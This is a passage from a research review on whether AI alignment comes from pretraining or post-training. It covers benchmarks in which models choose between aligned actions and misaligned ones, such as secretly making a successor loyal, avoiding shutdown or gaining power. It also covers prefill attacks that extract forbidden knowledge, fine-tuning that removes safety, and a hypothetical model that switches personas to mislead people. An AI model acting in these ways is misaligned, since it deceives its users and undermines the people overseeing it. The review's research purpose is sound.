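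Some of the match, though, comes from weaknesses in the chat models. When asked which way up a coin lies after several people have or haven't flipped it, the large Llama-2 and Gemma-2 chat models tended to reply that the chance was 50%. The small model also provides more help than TPO's reward model. It supplies about 20 tokens of a 200-token answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like Llama-2's, that is up to 300 bits, compared with fewer than 12 from TPO's reward model. The true figure must be much lower, because words like "So" are easy to predict, but all of this help comes from a fully post-trained model.

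In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3-70B and single words from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yang measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, which is usually two to five times as high in a base model as in its chat version. A few words, most of them near the start, were enough to lower the base model's branching factor to the range typical of chat models.

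Yang's replication doesn't measure whether the answers improved, but another experiment in the dissertation supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that random sampling hurts base models more than chat models. On multiple-choice science questions, with worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% and its Instruct version 78.5% when the sampling settings favoured probable tokens. With unrestricted sampling, the base model fell to 63.5% and the Instruct version only to 75.9%. On this test, post-training added almost no knowledge but made the model much more reliable under unrestricted sampling.

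Yang also measured which stage of post-training narrows the output most. In one set of models writing stories, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then lowered it to 2.17. SFT also lowered it more than DPO did in the 7B version of OLMo 2, but less in the 13B version.

### When the small model's words do harm

Having an assistant model supply some of a base model's words does not always help. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested this with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks. Some pairs improved a lot, while others did worse than the base model on its own. When a small Qwen model guided a larger one, scores fell on all six benchmarks. If chat models differed from base models only in manner, almost any competent assistant should have been able to help.

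Pairs in which the small model supplied more than about 20% of the tokens generally did worse. Gan and colleagues give an example in which the small model writes a plus sign where the problem needs a minus. The base model's predictions then become uncertain more often, so the small model supplies more of the text, reaching 28% of the tokens in a wrong answer. With a better guide model, 12% was enough for a correct answer. Limiting the small model's share to 15% didn't fix this, because the limit also blocked useful words. Differences in vocabulary didn't explain which pairs failed.

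The missing words therefore sometimes carry content that the small model has to get right. Gan and colleagues' own method averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. It improved results on the most difficult pairs by up to 50%.

A reward signal can guide a base model in place of a chat model. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a value model, which predicts from an unfinished answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. They used it to reweight the base model's most probable tokens, but only where the base model's predictions were uncertain. With guidance on as few as 20% of tokens, Qwen3 base models matched or beat their official post-trained versions in several settings.

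Guiding only the first part of an answer worked less well than guiding all of it, so the important choices aren't all at the start. As with TPO, much of the judgement came from outside the base model, in this case from a value model of the same size trained on a reward model's scores.

### What a new output layer can and can't supply

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, separated style from deeper changes in another way. They trained only the base model's last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The training adjusted this layer to match the chat model's probabilities as closely as possible. The altered model can choose different words, but it computes its internal state in the same way as the base model.

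These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Model | School mathematics, correct (%) | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Truthful and informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7 | 66 | 34 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.9 | 7 | 41 |
| Base fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8 | 84 | 42 |
| Base with a new output layer | 14.0 | 0 | 66 |
| Chat | 23.0 | 0 | 68 |

For the 7B and 13B models combined, the new output layer recovered all of the safety gain, 78% of the truthfulness gain, and 58% of the mathematics gain.

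Chen and colleagues show what was missing with a question about a bakery. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model adds the three prices and gets $203. With the new output layer, it begins "To find the total cost", as the chat model does, and correctly works out $204, $160 and $330. But it then adds these up to $894, while the chat model gets the correct total, $694. Lin and colleagues' method would count the digit that differs between these two totals as one shifted token, like "Thank" or "However".

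The layout of the solution was thus easy to transfer, and it got the base model most of the way to the answer. The final addition apparently depends on changes deeper in the network, though the base model might still have added the numbers correctly with a few more attempts or a better prompt.

The safety result seems to strongly support the idea that harmlessness is superficial, in the sense that the change is confined to the output layer. An output layer can't make a model refuse harmful requests and answer others unless the earlier layers already distinguish them, which fits the evidence on the refusal direction. A change to the output layer can still be large, since that layer has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B, and here it learned from the chat model. The test also used plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks.

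Fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 66% to 84%. A model can learn an assistant's format and also become more willing to help with any request, including harmful ones.

### Gains that grow with more data

If post-training teaches only format, its benefits should stop after a small number of examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* tested this by fine-tuning Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps. Performance followed a power law:

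performance ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by the same factor, and the curves hadn't levelled off when the data ran out.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 training examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training set grew to its full size.

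In the paper's comparison with LIMA-style training, GPT-4o as judge preferred the LIMA-style model's answers 84.4% of the time. Yet the LIMA-style model solved only 14.7% of the problems, while the model trained on mathematics solved 46.5%.

These results refute the claim that a few examples are enough. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the model already had the ability before fine-tuning, because low-temperature sampling alone can greatly improve a base model's mathematics score without teaching it anything. Fine-tuning on thousands of problems may also improve the score partly by making good solutions more probable. How much fine-tuning teaches the model depends on what counts as already having an ability, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues define in terms of description length.

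### Worse at predicting people

Post-training can also make a model worse at some tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 25.9 million responses, and measured how much probability different models assigned to what each person did.

Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, both small by the usual cutoff of about 0.2. But the difference has grown with each generation of Qwen's instruction-tuned models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models have improved at predicting people.

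In one experiment, participants pressed one key if a word existed in English and another if it didn't, and one participant pressed the wrong key for "seaplane". A model that predicts people should allow for such mistakes, but training rewards an assistant for being right. Binz and colleagues found some of the largest losses on reasoning tasks, where people often rely on shortcuts that post-training discourages.

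Post-trained models also give more predictable answers, which could make them worse at predicting varied human behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because their single most likely prediction was also right less often than the base model's. Post-training therefore did more than set a format, since it also changed which response was most probable.

Post-training may cause that change without adding new abilities, by moving the model towards one of the many characters it could already imitate, an assistant who is usually right. Further training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on earlier psychology data, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

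### Pretraining the same model on different text about AI

To find out why a base model behaves as it does, researchers have to change the pretraining text and train the model again, because comparing the model with its chat version can't show this. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports such an experiment with models of 6.9 billion parameters, at a cost of about $35,000 each. It studies the alignment prior, which is the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when prompted to act as a given character, in this case an AI assistant.

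They compared four models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- The filtered model learned from the same text without most discussion of AI. A list of blocked terms removed about 9% of the documents, and repeats of other documents took their place.
- A third model learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
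- A fourth model learned from the unfiltered text plus a similar amount about AI systems that face the same situations and behave well.

The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots.

To measure the alignment prior, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

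All four models then received the same post-training, with SFT on about 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action. After post-training, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
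|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, the model without those documents still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with them. Because the researchers chose what went into each model's pretraining, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of finished models.

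### The controls

The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents per question. A model could do well on these questions by remembering what the AI did in the documents. Tice and colleagues therefore wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, and misaligned choices on those questions still fell from 40% to 6%.

Small models are sensitive to wording and often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked every question in four wordings, each with both orders of the options, and averaged the results. Across seven benchmarks of general ability, the post-trained model with aligned documents averaged 45%, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model, so the added text modestly reduced general ability. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat each pretraining run, so we don't know how much the results would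 vary by chance.

With two options, random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model selected it 45% of the time and the model trained with documents about misaligned AI 51%, both close to chance. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour one position. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% when both orders are averaged, so some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may come from this position bias rather than from web text about AI.

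Guessing can't explain the 9%, however. It also can't explain why a model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time after the researchers added documents about misaligned AI only in the last billion tokens of base training. Text about AI can push a base model toward aligned or misaligned choices.

The effect seems fairly narrow. Stories in which a kind AI companion joins the cast of a classic novel helped much less than documents about the specific dangers in the test. The aligned documents barely changed most measures of personality and didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of unsafe behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

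### Post-training that taught something else

Post-training on more than two million examples lowered the unfiltered model's misaligned choices only from 45% to 34%. But the safety examples came from the same three collections used to train TPO's starting model to refuse. Those deal mostly with users' requests, while the test questions are about what the AI itself does when it has a chance to deceive people or gain power.

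Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and think it also explains why, without a system prompt, the model with aligned documents got slightly worse after post-training (from 9% to 13%). The persistent gap therefore shows that post-training on one kind of safety can leave pretrained tendencies relevant to another kind largely in place. Post-training aimed at reducing deception and power-seeking might well have closed the gap.

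Results from other models suggest that developers can get low misalignment rates without these synthetic documents. With the same system prompt, Llama-2-7B chose the misaligned action 19% of the time, OLMo 3 7B 13% and OLMo 2 7B 8%. These models differ from Tice and colleagues' models in many ways, so we can't tell which part of their training produced the low rates.

A base model's alignment prior doesn't reliably predict how the finished assistant will behave. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI was the worst of the four base models on the article questions, but after post-training it did better than the unfiltered model (21% against 34%, where lower is better). Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. When the same kind of documents came only at the end of base training, the post-trained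 model was still at 43%.

Another run also casts doubt on claims about pretraining itself. The researchers trained an ordinary base model on an extra billion tokens, half of them from documents about aligned AI. Its rate of misaligned choices fell to 1%. After post-training the rate was 9%, the same as for the model trained on such documents throughout. The extra training used fewer tokens than SFT, which used about four billion. The documents may matter because they describe how an AI should act in these situations, rather than because the model was trained on them before it became an assistant. Adding the same documents during post-training would test this.

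### The same lesson at different stages

*Beyond Safe Data* reports a comparison of this kind. The researchers split pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to label each one. They inserted a short verdict after each passage, "Safe" or "Unsafe", along with the type of any danger. A model pretrained on this text learns to judge what it has just written, and it stops if the verdict is "Unsafe". The answers then used for SFT included the same kind of verdicts.

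A second model saw the verdicts only in SFT. It recognised 80.4% of unsafe answers, while the model that saw verdicts in both stages recognised 91.2% but also raised slightly more false alarms. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also erased the habit faster in the SFT-only model.

The training stage did matter, but the model that saw verdicts in both stages also saw far more of them, across a much wider range of text. This makes it hard to separate the effect of learning earlier from the effect of learning more. The main models had only 1.7 billion parameters. In tests of different sizes, the SFT-only version improved quickly as models grew but never caught up.

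The researchers also tested whether removing harmful text from pretraining would be enough, using a small artificial world where medicines cause good or bad outcomes. The only forbidden knowledge is which medicine to use to cause a given harm. They removed every sentence that stated this directly but kept statements about side effects. After SFT, the model refused direct requests, but when an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, it gave the forbidden information 30.6% of the time. It could work backwards from statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure". Removing all mention of bad outcomes almost stopped this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. A base model can therefore have a harmful ability that no pretraining document spelled out.

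### Drifting back after further training

If post-training only adjusts what pretraining set, later training might undo it easily. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. (They are a different group from the one that studied power sampling.) Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. When further training disturbs a model that has learned from several datasets, they derive roughly that

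(size of a dataset) × (loss of fit to that dataset) = the same value for every dataset

Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes a particular distribution of text, which they list as its main limitation.

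In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during SFT, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and vice versa. Moving a later version back towards an earlier one was easier in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin. This is only indirect evidence that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining, because all three versions had already had some SFT and the later versions had already been trained on the earlier versions' data.

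In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost that safety faster, and the decline slowed as they approached the base model's behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of the small open model TinyLlama pretrained on more data. The levelling-off is the best evidence that the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour, because a model that was simply learning from unsafe examples might have kept getting worse.

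Elasticity would help explain why Tice and colleagues' gap survived post-training, and it gives developers a reason to train for safety during pretraining. But pretraining doesn't make a behaviour permanent. The model in *Beyond Safe Data* stayed largely safe when its developer controlled the fine-tuning, mixed in about 30 of the original SFT examples and prompted the model to give its verdict. Without those two protections, which a developer can't enforce once anyone can download the weights, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0% to 21% after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, and from 7% to 80% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

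## What it could mean to say where alignment lives

The argument from TPO to pretraining ends with the premise that a behaviour must already have been in the weights if it takes very little to bring it out. This sounds like common sense, but people who ask where a behaviour "lives" may be asking any of four questions:

- Which training stage caused the behaviour? Researchers can test this by leaving out a stage, or changing its data, and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.
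- How much information does it take to get the behaviour from a given set of weights? The information might be a prompt, some training examples or a judge's choices.
- Which internal parts of the network produce the behaviour?
- What has to be in place during use for the behaviour to appear?

### Four answers for one model

The answers can differ for a single model, such as Llama-2-7B. In Chen and colleagues' test, the base model helped with most harmful requests and the chat model with none, so post-training caused the chat model's reliable refusals. But URIAL's short prompt got most of the same behaviour from the base model, so specifying that behaviour takes little information.

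A third answer comes from looking at the model's internal parts. Adding a new output layer to the unchanged base network was also enough to stop every harmful request, though the real chat model may refuse in a different way. Unlike the chat model, the base model needs the prompt every time it is used.

It can therefore be true both that these refusals come from post-training and that they were latent in the base model. We also can't infer much about the size of a change from its location. The new output layer, for example, takes up about 260 megabytes, while URIAL's prompt takes up a few kilobytes.

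Even a finished assistant depends on how its input is formatted during use. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally surround a user's message. Instead of a poem, the model wrote the closing lines of a data file, as if the request were text stored in that file.

### A random text generator with a perfect judge

A program that picks every token at random, paired with a judge that never makes a mistake, would match the best model in the world if it had unlimited attempts. The program would eventually produce an answer as good as any assistant's, and the judge would pick it out. But nobody would say that helpfulness was latent in the program.

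When the generator is random, the judge supplies nearly all the information. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^901 texts of 200 tokens, and picking one takes about 2,990 bits. Even if 10^100 of those texts were good answers, the judge would have to supply about 2,660 bits. TPO's reward model supplies fewer than 12 bits per request, so the SFT model clearly contributes a great deal that the random generator doesn't. But a match with an aligned model shows that contribution only if we state the budget.

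A similar problem arises with real language models, because they give almost every text some probability. Li and Liu (2026) therefore argue, in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, that saying a base model could produce a behaviour means little. They ask instead whether the behaviour is in the model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can produce within a practical budget for sampling, search and training. In their terms, post-training elicits a capability when it makes an accessible behaviour more likely, and creates one when it makes an inaccessible behaviour accessible.

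The budget has to include attempts as well as information. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a model gets each step right one time in ten. If a checker checks only complete proofs, the model will produce a correct one about once in ten billion attempts. If the checker approves each step before the next, about 100 attempts at single steps are enough. The checker supplies about 33 bits in both cases, but the proof is practical to find only when each step is checked.

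Li and Liu describe behaviours like this proof as lying behind a barrier, and they say one way to cross it is a search that keeps good partial results. TPO's revisions are such a search. An answer could therefore be accessible to the SFT model under TPO but not under plain sampling, even though the weights are the same. Li and Liu accept that accessibility depends on the method and the budget, and don't offer a single way to measure it.

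### What an actor can play

A capacity is something a person or a model can do under the right conditions, while a disposition is what they tend to do in the situations they actually meet. A good actor can play a kind person or a cruel one after one line of direction, so a convincing performance as a saint tells us something about the actor's range but very little about how they treat people at home.

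Base models can portray many kinds of characters. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David gave her a lukewarm reference that left her chances slim. This is weak evidence that the model is disloyal, and a kind answer under URIAL is equally weak evidence that the model is kind. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short public version of Marks and colleagues' account, describes the Assistant at the base-model stage as "pure roleplay".

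The comparison is imperfect because a base model, unlike an actor, may have no character of its own outside the role. Its disposition is more like a range of behaviours that shifts with the text it is continuing. The alignment prior covers the part of that range that appears when the text describes an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues changed this prior by adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining.

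The fourth premise is right about capacity. If a few hundred words are enough to get a harmless answer from a base model, the model already had the capacity to write one. But harmlessness depends largely on what the model does when nobody supplies those words, and we can't infer that from its capacity.

### Training a prompt into the weights

A prompt's effect can also move into the weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced a method for this called context distillation. It starts from the early prompt made of fourteen sample conversations. Training then adjusts the model so that, without the prompt, it gives each possible text about the same probability as the original model gave it with the prompt. In symbols, training minimises

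KL divergence of p_θ(X) from p_0(X | C)

where C is the prompt, X is the text that follows, p_0 is the original model and p_θ is the model in training.

The distilled model behaved much like the prompted one. People comparing the two preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. None of the fourteen conversations shows the assistant refusing a request, so if either model refuses, the refusal probably comes from what it learned in pretraining about how such an assistant would act.

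Before distillation, the behaviour depends on a prompt that anyone can delete, but the distilled model behaves the same way without one. Someone who examined only the finished model would correctly say that post-training had put the behaviour there, although everything the model learned in that training came from the original model and fourteen conversations.

The same could happen with TPO. If someone fine-tuned the SFT model on the final answers from the loop, it would learn to give similar answers without the loop. Most people would then credit the improvement to training, although they had credited it to latent ability before the fine-tuning.

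This matters more for how secure the behaviour is than for where it came from. A user who controls the prompt can easily leave out fourteen conversations, but removing a distilled behaviour takes at least some effort, such as further training or a clever jailbreak.

### Measuring how much has to be added

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the question about information precise. In their framework, a task *T* consists of a set of possible inputs, the frequency of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems, and an answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A program's score on the task is its average score over the inputs.

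They define the complexity of the task at a target score δ as

C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ

A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to understand English as well as do arithmetic. With a language model's weights θ available, it could be much shorter. The conditional complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can use θ

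The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many complex tasks people care about, a short program can get a high score by using a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a cutoff for "short" or "high", so they plot the best score they can get at each program length.

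No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers build many programs and keep the best. Some programs put examples in a prompt, some fine-tune the model on a few examples, and others add a small set of new weights called an adapter. Prompts score best among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a few examples scores best at medium lengths, and adapters score best among the longest.

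Each program is a Python script plus whatever data or weights it needs, and its length is their total size in bits. Standard software libraries don't count toward the length. Each weight adds 16 bits. The model itself compresses the text, so predictable words take few bits. A token takes one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and about ten bits if the probability is one in a thousand.

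This way of counting is closely related to coverage. If a model gives an answer one time in a thousand, specifying that answer also takes about ten bits.

### From half a kilobyte to several gigabytes

Without help, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A 4,358-bit program, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

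Most of those bits may not carry information about the task. The script that puts examples in a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. If the 4,358-bit program is of this type, as most of the shortest ones are, the compressed prompt takes only 654 bits. A model could hardly learn arithmetic from so little text. The prompt probably shows it how to lay out a solution and where to put the answer.

The last few points took much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached its best score, about 78%, with a program of 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs did no better. For the base version of Olmo3-7B, the best scores took about 600 kilobytes in mathematics and 3 megabytes on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions. For SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, the mathematics score levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes.

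That last figure is probably far too high. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to about 6 gigabytes, so the program seems to be a complete retrained copy of the model. The training data took up only about 4 megabytes, and a program containing the data and the training instructions should be able to rebuild much the same model.

After post-training, lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits, or a little over a kilobyte, made almost no difference to the scores. The best scores also rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training lets much shorter programs reach it. The first claim is hard to dispute. Olmo3-7B's best mathematics score was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining.

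The second half needs more care. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the drop in program length, since a model already trained for a benchmark needs a shorter program to do well on it.

For most experiments, their base model was also the version saved at the end of the first phase of pretraining. For Olmo 3, this was before the midtraining that included Tülu 3 data, so those data can't explain why the base model needed so little information. But they may partly explain why the finished model needed even less. The comparison seems to count the effects of midtraining as effects of post-training.

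None of the tasks tests harmlessness, but URIAL gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. If its 671-word prompt is about 900 tokens and each token takes three bits to encode, the prompt and its script come to about 6,400 bits, or 800 bytes. So Llama-2-7B may need less than a kilobyte to refuse most plainly harmful requests. Refusing all of them could take much more, just as gaining the last few points in mathematics did.

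The definition also scores a program by its average over a fixed set of inputs, which is a poor measure of its worst-case performance. Someone could define a task that scores a model on the worst input an attacker finds, but nobody has measured how long a program would need to be to do well on that task.

Short programs can bring out harmful behaviour too. A program of less than a kilobyte may well be enough to turn a base model into either a kind assistant or a cruel one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the same measure to estimate how much easier a published model makes a dangerous task.

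### How long a program is TPO?

By these rules, a program that runs TPO has to include the reward model. At 16 gigabytes, the reward model is roughly 30 million times as long as the program that brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that ordinary file compression shrinks models like these by about a fifth, which hardly changes the comparison. The reward model can't be counted as a free software library either, because they reject hiding the solution to a task inside a library.

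This is consistent with the count of fewer than 12 bits, which covers only the reward model's choices for one request. The 16 gigabytes cover everything needed to make such choices for any request.

A defender of the fourth premise can reply that 16 gigabytes is only an upper bound, because a much shorter program might do the same job. This is a good reply, and it's possible to sketch some of the shorter programs.

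One such program would repeat the DPO training. It would need the roughly 64,000 requests and the reward model's choices, but not the answers, because the SFT model could generate those again. Even at 1,000 bits per request, this data would take up about 8 megabytes. But the DPO model scored far below TPO on Arena-Hard, so the program would reach only that lower score.

Another would fine-tune a copy of the 70B weights, which the program already has, into a reward model using preference data. Lambert and colleagues trained their Tülu 3 reward model on about 271,000 pairs of answers. If each pair takes 5,000 bits, the data come to about 170 megabytes, around a hundredth of 16 gigabytes. This would probably work, since developers commonly build reward models from language models.

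The shortest would tell the SFT model to judge its own answers, which might take less than a kilobyte. If that worked as well as TPO, it would be strong evidence that the SFT weights contained nearly everything needed for alignment. But nobody has run this test on TPO's starting model.

The 16 gigabytes therefore probably overstate what TPO adds by a factor of a hundred or more. But a loose upper bound doesn't show that the true figure is small. The TPO experiment is consistent with anything from under a kilobyte to well over 100 megabytes, and even the lowest figure would apply to the SFT weights, not to those of the base model.

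### Post-training as choosing a character

Researchers also disagree about what kind of change post-training makes. In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A strong version treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. If the Assistant gives a careful, honest answer in an example, characters who would answer that way become more likely.

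Some of the evidence comes from inside the models. Marks and colleagues describe work on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's activations along which the Assistant is close to helpful human professionals. The base versions of those models have the same direction. In another study they cite, the internal feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment in GPT-4o also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

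Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, investigated when such directions form. They took 17 versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during pretraining and had each one write as an evil character and as a harmless one. The difference between the average activations for the two characters gave a direction for "evil". They did the same for sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

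Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. When the researchers added these early directions to the finished assistant's activations, it showed more of the corresponding trait. The directions kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining. The direction for humour developed much more slowly than the one for evil.

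The researchers also added the directions to the model after each stage of post-training. SFT weakened the effect only for rudeness. DPO weakened the effects for evil and sycophancy, and later reinforcement learning reduced them little further. So the directions date from early pretraining, but the finished assistant learned not to act on them mostly during DPO.

This is good evidence that post-training keeps and reuses parts of the base model. It is weaker evidence that those parts control the assistant's normal behaviour, because adding a direction from outside shows only that the direction can influence the output. The evidence also covers only four traits, though a second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results.

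Refusal seems to carry over less completely from pretraining. Earlier work found that a refusal direction from a base model usually fails to steer its post-trained versions. Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found features specific to post-trained models. These were under 1% of the total in one study, and they often concerned refusal, false information, or questions about the model's emotions. The Assistant may therefore get most of its character from pretraining, while post-training still builds some of the mechanisms for refusing.

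### Post-training as bringing out abilities

Lambert's version of the "bringing out" view is about abilities more than character. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects, compares a language model to a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more from these improvements than from a new chassis. Similarly, post-training can greatly improve a model whose abilities mostly come from pretraining. For example, new post-training raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

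Lambert still objects to the word "superficial", because a base model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on other kinds of reasoning tests, which is far more than a change of format. In the newsletter, Lambert also treats this success as support for the elicitation view. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems got better results than supervised training on millions of worked solutions, and a method that needs so few problems is probably drawing on abilities the model already had. In the book, Lambert is more doubtful about the heaviest reinforcement learning.

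A large improvement doesn't by itself count against the elicitation view, since preference training can turn a very rare answer into the usual one. But if a model is trained on its own samples, the answer has to appear in those samples before training can make it more common.

Lambert admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model encountered it in pretraining. The evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. They think the elicitation view may become less accurate as developers do more post-training.

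Part of the disagreement is about where pretraining ends and post-training begins. Lambert counts midtraining as post-training, while the developers of Olmo 3 count it as part of making the base model. If midtraining teaches a model to follow instructions, one side will credit post-training and the other pretraining, even though they agree about what happened.

### Post-training as building a disposition

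On a third view, post-training gives a model tendencies that it didn't have before, even if it uses old abilities to act on them. The clearest evidence comes from a test in which Marks and colleagues wrote a user message offering one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, a task that ranks high among Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences in Anthropic's tests. Tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message ended just before the result of the toss, and the model had to continue it.

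Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. Post-training trained the model on the Assistant's replies, but it also changed how the model predicted a coin toss in the user's message.

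This is hard to explain if post-training only selects a character for the Assistant, since the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. Either way, the base model didn't have this tendency by default. It could presumably have favoured the harmless outcome in a suitable story, so the new disposition probably relies on a capacity the model already had.

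A disposition could even arise without belonging to any character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate Alice except when the Olympics come up, and then switch to Bob. Neither character lies, but the system still misleads people. Pretraining would produce both characters, and post-training would produce the rule for switching between them.

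### When both stages are needed

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to build an assistant's values into a model from the start of pretraining. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the assistant, and had another language model write first-person comments applying those principles to ordinary documents. They inserted the comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, with a marker for the assistant before each one. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

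They trained models with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared throughout one model's pretraining data and only near the end of another's. Both models then had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, in which the assistant speaks in the same voice as the comments.

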